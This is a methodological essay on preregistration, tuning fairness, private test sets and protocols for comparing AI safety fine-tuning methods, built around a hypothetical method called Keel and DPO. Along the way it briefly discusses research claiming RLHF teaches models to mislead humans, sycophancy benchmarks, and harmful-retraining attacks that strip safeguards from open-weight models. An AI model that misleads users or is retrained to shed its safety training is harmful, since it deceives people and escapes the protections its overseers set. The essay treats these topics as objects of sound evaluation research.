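*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) distinguishes analyses that followed a plan from those added later. The paper examines a common way of scoring explanations of features. A language model reads an explanation and some short texts with marked words, then decides whether the marked words in each text fit the explanation. Researchers use the model's accuracy to compare sparse autoencoders or methods for writing explanations.

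In stored data from Neuronpedia, Chen found an average of 3.6 marked words in texts where a feature was inactive and 1.9 in texts where it was active. Someone could therefore guess most answers by counting marks, without reading the explanation. Accuracy in the following table is the average of the success rates on the two kinds of text.

| Analysis | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rule that knows how many marks the inactive texts have, 500 features of GPT-2 small | Registered | 96.9%, against 83.8% for language models |
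| Counting rule without that knowledge, same features | Chosen after seeing the data | 90.5%, against 83.8% |
| Same rule, unchanged, 500 new features | Registered | 90.2%, against 84.4% |
| Same rule, 27 scoring runs on a Gemma model | Chosen after seeing the data | 83.7%, against 79.4%, too uncertain to call |
| Effect of a related cue on the ranking of features | Registered | None shown |

Chen found the rule without special knowledge by exploring, froze it, and then tested it on features that weren't used to find it. The result hardly changed. This test is a small confirmatory study within a largely exploratory paper, and it supports only the claim that the rule beats the stored language-model scores on features of this one sparse autoencoder.

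The null result on rankings is weaker evidence than it appears, because it remains unknown whether the test would detect a real change. When Chen checked the test by planting an artificial cue in the data, the ranking barely changed. In a separate registered experiment, Chen removed the differences in marking, and a Llama model's accuracy changed by only 0.1 percentage points, so the model apparently wasn't counting marks. The scores are less informative about explanations than researchers assumed, but nothing so far shows that published rankings are wrong.

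An appendix lists the registered analyses with their decision rules, the deviations, the unregistered analyses and one planned analysis that Chen never ran. Readers can't yet compare the list with the original plan, which Chen intends to release with the code. Until then, readers have to trust Chen's labels, though these are far more specific than a general statement that the study was preregistered.

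### What the field can confirm now

Interpretability researchers have not agreed on whether to explain a model in terms of single neurons, features, circuits or whole layers. Even features are unstable. Chanin cites work in which only about 30% of them reappeared when researchers trained the same sparse autoencoder with a new seed. A feature named in a hypothesis may therefore be missing from the next sparse autoencoder.

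This rules out some confirmatory studies. Nobody can usefully register the hypothesis that a certain circuit is the true explanation of a behaviour, or that one design finds the best features, while there is no accepted way to measure either. A protocol would have to name a measure that few people have reason to trust, and the result would mostly reflect that measure. Reporting many specifications, as Mahale did, is more informative at this stage. But it would be too much to conclude, as some do of any field without strong theory, that confirmation has to wait altogether. Several narrower questions are ready for a test:

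- Does a named measure for sparse autoencoders rise with training on model families where nobody has tried it?
- Does a probe for a named property, at a named layer, do better than probes on randomised copies?
- Does a shortcut found in one set of explanation scores also work on another set?
- Does a steering method beat prompting on a list of concepts that neither method's supporters chose?

Each has an outcome observable without first agreeing on what a feature is. The last would also help resolve the AxBench dispute. Someone with no stake in the dispute would choose the concepts before anyone searched for matching features, and every method would get the same concepts and the same number of trials for setting its steering strength. If a sparse autoencoder had no suitable feature for a concept, that concept would stay in the average with the nearest feature's score, because dropping it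 would bias the comparison, just as removing the patients for whom a drug failed would bias a clinical trial.

Safety researchers most want to answer questions such as whether interpretability could reveal that a model is deceiving its users. Detecting labelled concepts is a more practical place to start, because a detector is either right or wrong about a labelled example. In AxBench, features chosen by their labels were poor detectors, with an average score of 0.695 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Features chosen with labelled examples scored 0.917, and the simple difference in means scored 0.942. A team could register the same comparison for harmful requests, using separate examples for choosing features and for testing.

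## Comparisons of safety fine-tuning, unreported tuning and private test sets

Researchers can test an attack or a detector on a finished model, but to compare safety fine-tuning methods they have to train a model with each one. The training settings can affect the result as much as the choice of method. Researchers can report the final settings without saying how many others they tried, or how much effort they put into tuning the rival methods.

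### One comparison, step by step

Suppose a team has invented a fine-tuning method, Keel, and wants to show that it makes models safer than direct preference optimisation (DPO) does. DPO is a standard method that trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, one of them marked as better. For a request x with a better answer y₁ and a worse answer y₂, DPO minimises:

−log σ(β × [log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x))])

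Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability before this training began, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as the model favours the better answer more than it did before this training. The team has to choose β, which controls how closely the model stays to its starting point, and the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Both are hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers choose and the model doesn't learn.

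Results can influence the comparison at every step:

| Step | What the team chooses | How a choice could follow results |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The model that both methods start from | The team tries three and reports the one on which Keel gains most |
| Training data | The answer pairs and their number | It removes some of the data after Keel does badly |
| Hyperparameters | β, learning rate, length of training | It searches longer for Keel than for DPO |
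| Seeds | The random order of the data, the number of runs | It repeats a poor run of Keel but not of DPO |
| Safety benchmarks | Requests, answer format, judge | It drops a benchmark that Keel loses |
| Usefulness benchmarks | Tests of general ability, the largest acceptable loss | It sets the acceptable loss just above Keel's |

The last row matters because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests. If Keel lowers general ability by 4 points and DPO lowers it by 2, Keel can win on safety under a 5-point limit but is disqualified under a 3-point limit.

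The team can't avoid the problem by leaving the settings alone. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained models of several sizes over a dense grid of settings and found that DPO's performance depends strongly on both β and the learning rate. The loss on held-out answer pairs poorly predicted which settings would do best on benchmarks. Mahadik concludes that researchers need to tune DPO for each model, dataset and evaluation objective. Researchers therefore have to look at benchmark scores while tuning, and need other test items for the final comparison.

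Equal tuning is also hard to define when methods have different settings. *Pre-DPO* (2025), a paper about a modified form of DPO, tried seven values of β for ordinary DPO and 12 combinations of β and a second setting for a rival method, SimPO. It then tested four learning rates with the best two candidates for each method, for a total of 15 DPO runs and 20 SimPO runs. SimPO had more runs but only two values of β. Readers may disagree about whether this was fair, but they can judge for themselves because the paper lists the settings it tried.

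### Fifty trials against one

If two methods are equally good, the one that is tuned much more can score higher. Suppose the true safety scores of Keel and DPO have the same average and vary between settings with a standard deviation of 4 points. Random measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points, so the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5 points.

The team tries 50 settings for Keel and reports the best. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 50 is on average 2.25 standard deviations, or 11.2 points, above the mean. The team tries only one arbitrary setting for DPO, so DPO's expected score is the mean.

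When the team retests Keel's best model on new items, the model keeps, on average, 4²/5² = 64% of its lead. That share came from its good setting, and the rest came from luck.

| Trials for DPO (Keel always gets 50) | Keel's reported lead | Keel's lead on new test items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 points | 7.2 points |
| 5 | 5.4 points | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 3.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 1.9 points | 1.2 points |
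| 50 | 0 | 0 |

A separate test set therefore removes only part of the false lead. The 7.2 points are a real difference between two trained models, and a developer who had to pick one of them should pick Keel's. But it would be a mistake to credit the method with gains that came from the search. Most of the gap closes once DPO gets 20 trials, so the false lead is largest when DPO gets a single run with default settings. Even that run could do fairly well if someone had already tuned the defaults on a similar model.

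### Rechecking the baselines

The best-known recent check of baselines concerns mathematical reasoning, not safety. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers that reported improving a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. They compared the papers' scores for the models before this training with scores from the models' developers or from standardised evaluations. In most of the papers, the starting score was much too low, and in several, the trained model did worse than the original model did when tested properly.

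One of the papers reported that even random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a set of maths problems by 21.4 points, from about 49%. A standardised evaluation had put the same model at 64.3% before this training, and measured from that score the gain would be only about 6 points. The low starting scores could have come from the evaluation settings, such as the prompt, the limit on answer length or the way the software extracted the final answer. Training may have taught the model mainly to cope with those settings.

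But Chandak and colleagues did not rerun anything. A commenter on *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM*, a forum version of their work, pointed out that better evaluation settings might also add 15 points to the trained model's score, which would leave the gain intact. Chandak and colleagues agreed that it would be better to test all the models the same way, but to their knowledge none of the papers had released its trained models. Their check shows that the evidence for these gains was insufficient, not that the gains were false. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, go too far in calling it a failed replication. They also cite a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than standard numerical methods. Of these, 60 under-reported the performance of the standard methods, so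 weak baselines also occur outside language model research.

A more direct approach is to retune all the competing methods under the same rules. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, did this for DPO and seven other methods that learn from pairs of answers. They tried the same four learning rates and at least six values of β for each method. In summarising Reddit posts, seven of the eight methods won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons, and the eighth, ASFT, won 87.2%.

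Tuning β alone added 43.4 points to ASFT's result. With β fixed at 1, ASFT would have scored about 49 points below the best method instead of about 5. But the original ASFT had no β, so Gorbatovski and colleagues partly redesigned the method as well as tuning it.

They report that advantages claimed in earlier papers often disappeared, but one difference remained. Some of the methods, including DPO, learn from the gap between the better and worse answers, while others separately make the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. On an instruction-following benchmark with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the four methods that use the gap scored 19.0% to 21.5%, and the other four scored 13.5% to 17.3%. There are 70 ways to choose four methods from eight, so if the grouping were irrelevant, the four that use the gap would take the top four places with probability 1/70, or about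 0.014. The same split appeared on a Mistral model, which makes it more convincing. None of these tests measured safety. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that the best variant depends on the benchmark and the starting model.

Rechecks can uncover more basic faults than unequal tuning, such as bugs. An influential safety paper argued that training on human feedback can unintentionally teach models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of that paper's evidence to major bugs in the training set-up. They corrected the bugs in one experiment and found no support for the original claim.

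### Safeguards that depend on the seed

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, since its weights are public, and retraining can remove its safety training. By 2024 several teams had proposed safeguards meant to survive this. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the tests of two of these safeguards, RepNoise and TAR.

For RepNoise, they used the original team's model, code, data, settings and scoring. They changed only the order of the training data, which they shuffled because the original code gave the same result every time. They ran the test five times with different seeds. For both safeguards, changing the seed was enough to make the protection fail in some runs. Other small changes could also alter the verdict, such as using different software for the same training procedure or changing the prompt template in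 the final test.

A single run is especially misleading for a safeguard, since an attacker who fails can try again. If a safeguard fails on 30% of seeds, it has a 70% chance of passing one run but about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of passing all five of five runs.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) later standardised these tests. It lists four well-known defences and three common safety tests, and no test was used to evaluate more than one of the defences. It also cites a review which found that papers introducing defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, while outside testers had confirmed resistance to several hundred at most. Testing against a weak attack can therefore make a defence look good, just as comparing it with a weak baseline can.

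TamperBench includes a search over 40 settings for every combination of attack and model. Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful result among those where the model's score on a test of general ability fell by no more than 10%. The worst result exceeded 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 for all 21 models, including several with published defences.

The usefulness test was essential for judging TAR. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but even before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on general ability, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 8 percentage points of that 27-point gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

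In a further comparison of seven defences, Hossain and colleagues tuned the attacks but ran each defence with the default settings from its original paper. This is reasonable for testing whether a determined attacker can break a defence, but less suitable for ranking defences, because some defaults may transfer better than others to a new model. They therefore tuned two of the defences against a weaker attack. Tuning one of them, Booster, reduced the harmfulness score on a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every version of both defences still scored 0.82 or higher. Their main conclusion held when these two defences were tuned too, but a ranking based on the weaker attack could have depended entirely on which defences were tuned.

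Developers rarely publish such tests. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported tests of harmful retraining before release.

### When the answer format changes the score

A team that has tuned all its methods fairly can still choose how to measure safety. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how much this choice matters. The main experiment tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, running each model directly and inside each of three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work. One scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, and another added a critic. The third, map-reduce, split each question into parts, answered them in separate model calls and combined the answers.

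Gringras collected 62,808 records and analysed 60,112, after removing empty responses, records from the wrong model or prompt, and some others. Before collecting data, Gringras posted on the Open Science Framework the hypotheses, the scoring method and a margin of 2 percentage points for "no meaningful difference". The step-by-step and critic scaffolds each lowered measured safety by 0.8 points, within the margin, while map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points.

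Much of the interest lies in why. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up the question. Gringras then ran 4,400 further tests in which five models answered the same questions with and without options:

| Benchmark | Change in score when the options are removed |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinion) | +19.6 points |
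| Social bias | +4.8 points |
| Factual questions about AI | −1.0 points, not significant |
| General knowledge | −9.2 points |

The format even changed which model ranked first on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 did best with multiple choice and Claude Opus 4.6 with open answers. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open ones, so the gaps combine the effects of format and scoring. This is one more reason to fix both before comparing fine-tuning methods, since a model trained on free-text refusals might do well in one format and badly in the other.

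Averages also hid opposite effects. With the map-reduce scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on sycophancy, while Llama 4 gained 18.8. Benchmark choice explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, and scaffold choice explained 0.5%.

The study also illustrates what registration can and can't do. Gringras had to add the sycophancy benchmark after discovering that the registered items tested factual knowledge rather than sycophancy. The paper logs this and other departures from the plan. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier account of the study, reports that three of five registered predictions about the direction of effects were wrong. It also describes the format experiment as confirmatory and gives a gap of 16.2 points for social bias. The October version of the paper gives 4.8 points and calls the experiment exploratory because Gringras designed it in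 response to the earlier results, although the design was frozen before the new data came in. Fukui's abstract on "alignment backfire", by contrast, described an exploratory study as preregistered.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

A fine-tuning method can also raise a safety score by making the model more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, studied this across 26 chat models. They put the models' scores on standard ability tests into a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and put all the columns on the same scale. They then found the weighting of the tests that best separates the models, known as the first principal component (PC₁), and calculated:

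capability score of model i = (B × PC₁)ᵢ

This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the table. Finally, they compared the models' ranking on each safety benchmark with their ranking on capability. Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with capability. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

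Ren and colleagues warn that developers could present ordinary progress as safety progress on such benchmarks. A model that is safer only because it is more capable is still welcome to a user choosing a model, but it doesn't support the claim that a particular safety method works. The correlations also compare models of very different sizes, so they don't show how a score will change when a team trains the same base model with two different methods. A team can find out by reporting each trained model's general ability next to its safety score.

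### What private test sets protect against

If developers can see a benchmark's items, they may train on the answers, either deliberately or by accident when copies end up in the training data. A private test set prevents this as long as the items stay secret. Secrecy is harder to keep when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because the evaluator has to send the items there.

Keeping the test items secret doesn't stop a developer from submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Chatbot Arena has no fixed test set, because users keep writing new prompts, but developers could test unreleased models there privately. Singh and colleagues analysed data on 2 million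 comparisons and 243 models. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4 and found none from academic laboratories.

They also submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of another model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097. A developer who could withdraw the lower score would have gained in both cases. The paper discloses that several members of the team work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

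The leaderboard's operators disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any developer may test several versions and that this policy had been public since March 2024. It also objects to Singh and colleagues' simulation of how much a developer gains by picking the best version. They report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena says the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Its own simulation, based on real votes, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual scale for such scores, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons, and an 11-point lead about 52%.

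LMArena is right that the 17-point difference between the identical copies is unremarkable, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. But a developer who picks the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of chance variation.

In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators separate luck from real differences between versions. They argue that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model, and that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes arrive. LMArena promised that if a developer tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. If luck added 11 points to a version's score after 3,000 votes, and those votes still count, 2,000 new votes would reduce the excess to about 11 × 3,000/5,000 = 6.6 points. Discarding the votes used to pick the version would remove the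 whole excess immediately.

Real differences between versions cause another problem if the public receives a different version from the one on the leaderboard. In April 2025, the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the publicly released version separately.

Singh and colleagues recommend a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time. The ban is more important, because readers can allow for selection only if they know, for example, that a score is the best of 27.

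### Why a hidden set wears out

Chatbot Arena at least collects new votes, but a lucky score on a fixed hidden set persists because the winning version will do just as well on the same items next time. Suppose a set has 500 harmful requests and a developer submits 50 versions, each of which would refuse 80% of such requests in the long run. If the versions' errors are independent, the scores have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points, and the highest-scoring version will appear about 4 points safer than it is. If the developer builds 50 more versions from that one and selects again, this overestimate can grow.

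In principle, someone can even use the scores to work out many of the answers. Suppose a hidden set has 500 yes-or-no questions on whether a model should refuse a request. Someone who knows nothing about the answers submits 101 sets of random guesses and learns only the total score of each. By chance, a typical set will score about 1.8 percentage points above or below 50%. The guesser reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, so that all 101 are slightly better than chance, and then takes a majority vote on each question. The combined answers will be right about 64% of the time on the hidden set, but only 50% of the time on new questions.

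Developers can do this without meaning to, since each decision to keep a version for its higher score uses a little of the same information. An evaluator can slow the process by limiting submissions, reporting rounded scores and replacing test items regularly. The evaluator can also keep a second set for a single final test.

### Who could check a company's protocol

Outsiders can compare a registered protocol with a published paper, but they may have little to compare the protocol with when a company keeps the data, the runs and the rejected versions private.

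A company can commit to a confidential protocol by publishing its hash, a short code that a standard program calculates from a document. Changing a single character changes the hash. When the company later releases the protocol, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text is the same. The company should add a long random string to the document before calculating the hash, because outsiders could otherwise guess the text of a short protocol and check their guesses against the published hash.

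A hash proves that a document existed by a certain date, but not that the company hadn't already run the tests or that this was its only protocol. A company could write ten protocols that name different benchmarks, publish ten hashes and later reveal only the protocol that turned out well. To rule this out, it would have to publish its hashes in a numbered list and eventually reveal or account for the protocol behind each one.

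Run logs would help with the timing. If every entry contains the hash of the previous entry, and the company regularly publishes the latest hash, nobody can delete a run later without breaking the chain. Staff could still run tests outside the log, but an auditor could compare the log with records of computing use, which should reveal missing training runs. Missing evaluations would be harder to find, since a few thousand test responses may cost only $40.

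An outside evaluator can protect the final test better by keeping the items, running each version itself and publishing how many versions it received. A hash of the model's weights would let someone with access to the released model confirm that it is the one the evaluator tested, without making the weights public. But the evaluator needs the right to publish unfavourable results, or the company can select among evaluations instead of benchmarks. The evaluator also can't tell from the final test whether the company tuned a rival method fairly. To check, it would need the logs or have to tune the rival itself.

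Reporting standards cover some of this ground. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what developers should disclose when they publish tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Among other things, they ask developers to state:

- the exact model version, the safety measures active during the test and the techniques used to get the model's best performance;
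- the number of test items, how people or a model graded the answers, and how far graders agreed;
- the number of runs, average or maximum scores, and the uncertainty;
- what results would have shown the conclusions to be wrong, and whether the developer had registered these conditions in advance;
- how much time staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer should give it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. This could also work for tuning records kept secret for commercial reasons.

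STREAM is a reporting standard, and McCaslin and colleagues stress that it doesn't measure the quality of the tests themselves. A developer can comply by stating that it registered nothing. They mention that the practice of testing many model versions on leaderboards might spread to safety evaluations, but their summary checklist has no item for the number of versions a developer tested and rejected. Such an item would add a single line to a report, and an auditor with access to the run log could check it.

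## What a protocol written in advance has to fix

A company can use a hash to prove that its protocol existed by a certain date, but this helps little if the protocol is vague. Suppose the team that invented Keel, the fine-tuning method from the previous section, writes only that it will compare Keel with DPO "on standard safety benchmarks". The team can still choose the benchmarks, the judge, the settings and how to average the scores after seeing the results, without violating the protocol.

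According to a form from the Open Science Framework, a plan is detailed enough if someone else could run the same analysis from the document alone. Lange's master's thesis, *Confirmatory studies in methodological statistical research* (2022), applies this test to comparisons of methods. Registration alone doesn't guarantee enough detail. Researchers can complete all 24 items in the World Health Organization's standard entry for registering a clinical trial without specifying how they will analyse the data.

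### What any comparison of methods has to settle

Clinical trials have standard protocol templates. Research on methods had none, so Lange and colleagues drew up a list of items for a protocol to include. For confirmatory studies, researchers have to state their hypotheses and define terms such as "similar" and "performs better". "Keel is as safe as DPO" needs a different test from "Keel is safer than DPO", because failing to find a difference doesn't show that two methods are similar.

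The protocol also has to describe where the datasets come from, the rules for including and excluding them, and the outcome of the selection. In the thesis, Lange recommends finishing the selection before registration and listing every dataset in the protocol. If the protocol gave only the rules, a team could slightly change one after seeing the results to exclude an unfavorable dataset. Selecting early also lets the team find out before registration if too few datasets qualify. However, researchers have to open the data to check it, and readers have to trust that they did nothing more. Lange suggests leaving this check to people who have no part in planning the study.

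Researchers should justify the number of datasets they use. If they can't get more, they can still calculate how large a difference the study is likely to detect.

The list includes separate tuning details for each method. Researchers can't know the best settings in advance, but they can fix the range of settings to try, the number of trials and the data for choosing among the settings. They can then record the chosen settings before they open the test data. The blog post *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* proposes a two-part protocol for a similar reason, arguing that fixing the type of model in advance can be needlessly restrictive when the aim is to predict well.

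For each hypothesis, the analysis plan specifies the metric, the statistical technique and the result that would count as support. It also needs backup plans for common problems, such as a method that crashes on some datasets. Otherwise, the team has to decide how to score the crash when it may already know which option favours its method.

Finally, researchers should state what they already know about the datasets, which preliminary analyses they have run and whether they have a stake in any of the methods. If they do, they can limit its effect by hiding the methods' names from whoever analyses the results. For a popular benchmark, they can at least say which published scores they knew.

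### What language models add

Vaccaro proposes a template for experiments on AI agents, and most of it applies to safety comparisons. Researchers should give the model's exact identifier, because a name such as "GPT-4" covers several versions. If they use a model through a provider's servers, they should also give the date, because its behaviour can change while the name stays the same. For an open-weight model, they should give the hash of the weights and say whether the weights are compressed. They should also report the settings that control randomness and any limits on length, time and retries. They must include every prompt word for word, since small changes in wording or format can alter the answers.

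If a language model acts as judge, the protocol has to specify the judge's version and prompt, and what to do when judges disagree or refuse to score a response. It also has to specify how to treat refusals and malformed responses from the model under test. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, answers 20 of them harmfully, refuses 60 and returns 20 empty replies. Its rate of harmful answers is 20% if empty replies count as harmless, 25% if the team excludes them and 40% if they count as failures. Counting empty replies as harmless would favour a fine-tuning method that damages the model so that it returns more of them.

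*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* adds rules for extracting an answer from the model's text and for deciding which models qualify for the test, which is harder when the model doesn't exist yet.

Researchers who want to show that a result holds across prompts or models have to list all the prompts or models beforehand and report the results for every one, so that they can't pick the few that agree. The template also allows plans that depend on a pilot, as long as researchers write the decision rule before running it. For example, a safety team could write that if both methods give harmful answers to fewer than 2% of the pilot requests, it will switch to a harder set named in the plan.

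Researchers must also disclose how many prompts they tried in pilots, which models they tested and whether the results influenced their hypotheses. They can legitimately try fifteen prompts, but they may have kept the fifteenth because it gave the result they expected.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, divides the evaluation of an AI system into six successive phases: goals, design, planning, data collection, analysis and conclusions. The team registers its plan at the end of the third phase and adds a final report, including any deviations from the plan, at the end of the sixth. PREP-Eval also separates a project's purpose from its technical objective. For example, a developer's purpose might be to decide whether to replace DPO in its next model, while the technical objective is to estimate the difference in harmful answers. This separation helps to expose a comparison that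 measures something precisely but doesn't help with the decision.

Carro and colleagues also argue that public registration discourages teams from registering studies they have already run. Outsiders may comment on the plan, and if a reviewer requires even a small change, the old results no longer fit the revised plan.

PREP-Eval allows more changes than a confirmatory study should. Teams may run pilots after registration and change the protocol if they document the changes, and they may "adjust the analysis plan" after a first look at the full data. Documentation makes such changes visible, but an analysis chosen after seeing the data is still exploratory. The evidence for PREP-Eval is also limited so far. Its six worked examples show that it can describe an evaluation but not that it improves one, because five apply it to existing studies and the sixth is hypothetical. Carro and colleagues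 consider it unsuitable for evaluations with very short deadlines, which could rule out using it for some tests shortly before a model's release.

### A protocol that someone carried out

Lange's thesis includes a template and a large study that follows it. The study is about how much data it takes to predict a yes-or-no outcome with logistic regression and with random forests, which combine many decision trees. Researchers often measure this in events per variable, the number of cases in the rarer outcome group divided by the number of variables. For example, 50 relapses among 200 patients, with five variables, gives ten events per variable.

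An earlier study with three simulated datasets had concluded that random forests need far more data. Lange turned two of its results into hypotheses about real datasets:

- Random forests need more events per variable than logistic regression to come within 5% of the performance they reach with all the training data.
- Even with 500 events per variable, random forests score more than 0.01 higher on their training data than on new data. The measure is the AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

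Lange started with the 22,160 datasets on the public platform OpenML. Automatic checks reduced these to 752, and manual checks reduced them to 128. Of these, 39 contained the same type of chemical data, so Lange kept only the largest, which left 90. Lange used a random 15 for a pilot and the other 75 for the main study. The pilot was used to estimate how much results vary between datasets. Even if the true variation was twice as large as estimated, 75 datasets would give at least an 80% chance of detecting that random forests need twice as much data.

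The results supported both hypotheses. Logistic regression needed about 7 events per variable on average and random forests about 19, a ratio of 2.7. The average gap between training data and new data was 0.107, about ten times the threshold. The planned test assumed a normal distribution, which the results did not follow, so Lange used the backup test named in the protocol. Both tests led to the same conclusion.

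Lange then tried 2,160 combinations of other choices. Logistic regression never needed more data on average than random forests, and in 160 combinations the two methods needed the same amount. But the ratio ranged from 1.39 to 9.78 when only the performance measure and the 5% threshold were changed. Without a protocol, a researcher could have reported that random forests need almost ten times as much data, and readers could not have known that this was the most extreme result available.

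The study's results agreed with the earlier simulations more in direction than in size. The simulations had suggested that logistic regression needs 20 to 50 events per variable, although they defined stable performance differently. Lange also admits that the 5% threshold was more or less arbitrary. Fixing the threshold in advance kept the results from influencing it, but didn't make 5% the right choice. A team that can't justify one choice over another can instead register a multiverse analysis, with a rule for combining the results.

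Lange followed the protocol when testing the hypotheses, but expanded the planned check of other choices from 144 combinations to 2,160. This was an easier case than most safety comparisons, because Lange had no preference between two long-established methods. Even so, selecting the datasets took most of the time spent on the protocol.

### A short protocol for Keel and DPO

If the team behind Keel has already published an exploratory comparison in which Keel won on 7 of 10 benchmarks, the team could register the following protocol.

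> 1. **Hypothesis.** When we fine-tune the named base model, Keel produces a lower rate of harmful answers than DPO on more than half of the benchmarks in the population defined below.
> 2. **Benchmarks.** The population is all public English benchmarks in a named index that have at least 200 harmful requests and call for free-text answers. We exclude any that we used to develop Keel. If two share more than 10% of their requests, we keep the larger. A program has drawn 37 at random, along with an ordered reserve list of eight. We attach both lists and will use 200 random requests from each benchmark.
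> 3. **Tuning.** Both methods start from the same weights and use the same training data. Each gets 20 trials, including any that crash, with settings drawn at random from the attached ranges. Among the settings that lower general ability by no more than 3 points, we choose the one with the fewest harmful answers on a separate set of requests. We then train five final models per method, using seeds 1 to 5.
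> 4. **Primary outcome.** For each benchmark, we average the rate of harmful answers over the five models. The attachment gives the judge's version, prompt and threshold. Refusals count as harmless. Empty or unreadable answers count as harmful, so that a method can't win by breaking the model.
> 5. **Decision rule.** The results support the hypothesis if Keel has the lower rate on at least 24 of the 37 benchmarks. A tie counts against Keel. If either method's final models lose an average of more than 3 points of general ability, we will call the comparison inconclusive. We will publish any outcome.
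> 6. **Broken benchmarks.** Before we test any final model, two people who have seen no scores read 50 requests from each benchmark. If they find more than five harmless requests, or if the files don't load, we take the next benchmark on the reserve list. If we discover a fault later, the benchmark stays in the main analysis and we also report the result without it.
> 7. **Exploratory analyses.** These include the size of Keel's lead, differences between types of harm, results with other judges and any analyses we think of later.
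> 8. **Prior knowledge and stake.** We invented Keel and tried 31 versions of it, none of them on the 37 benchmarks or the reserves. We have seen published DPO scores on 12 of the 37. A colleague who had no part in Keel will tune DPO, and the analyst will see the methods labelled only A and B.

The study requires 40 training runs for tuning and 10 for the final models. The final test needs 37 × 200 × 10 = 74,000 responses, which cost $740 at one cent each.

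The decision rule treats a lead of 0.1 points as a win. A team that cares about the size of the lead could set a minimum. *The norm, not the labels* (2026), which compares neural networks for stress analysis in engineering, counts a difference only if it exceeds both 10% and twice its standard error across training seeds. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, offers a precedent for the "inconclusive" outcome: it registered "undefined" as a possible verdict for comparisons that the data couldn't support.

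### Why 37 benchmarks

The protocol uses a sign test, which counts how many benchmarks Keel wins and ignores the margins. If the methods are equally good, each benchmark is like a coin toss. With ten benchmarks, the chance of at least eight wins is 56/1,024, or 5.5%, just above the usual 5% limit. The chance of at least nine is 11/1,024, or 1.1%, so Keel would have to win at least nine.

If Keel truly wins on 70% of benchmarks, as in the exploratory comparison, its chance of winning at least nine out of ten is:

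10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.121 + 0.028 ≈ 15%

A test with ten benchmarks would therefore miss this advantage about 85% of the time.

| Benchmarks | Wins needed | Chance of passing if the methods are equal | Chance of passing if Keel wins 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 15% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 42% |
| 30 | 20 | 4.9% | 73% |
| 37 | 24 | 4.9% | 81% |

The reserve list matters because losing even one benchmark would lower Keel's chance of passing to 74%. Keel would still need 24 wins, but from only 36 benchmarks.

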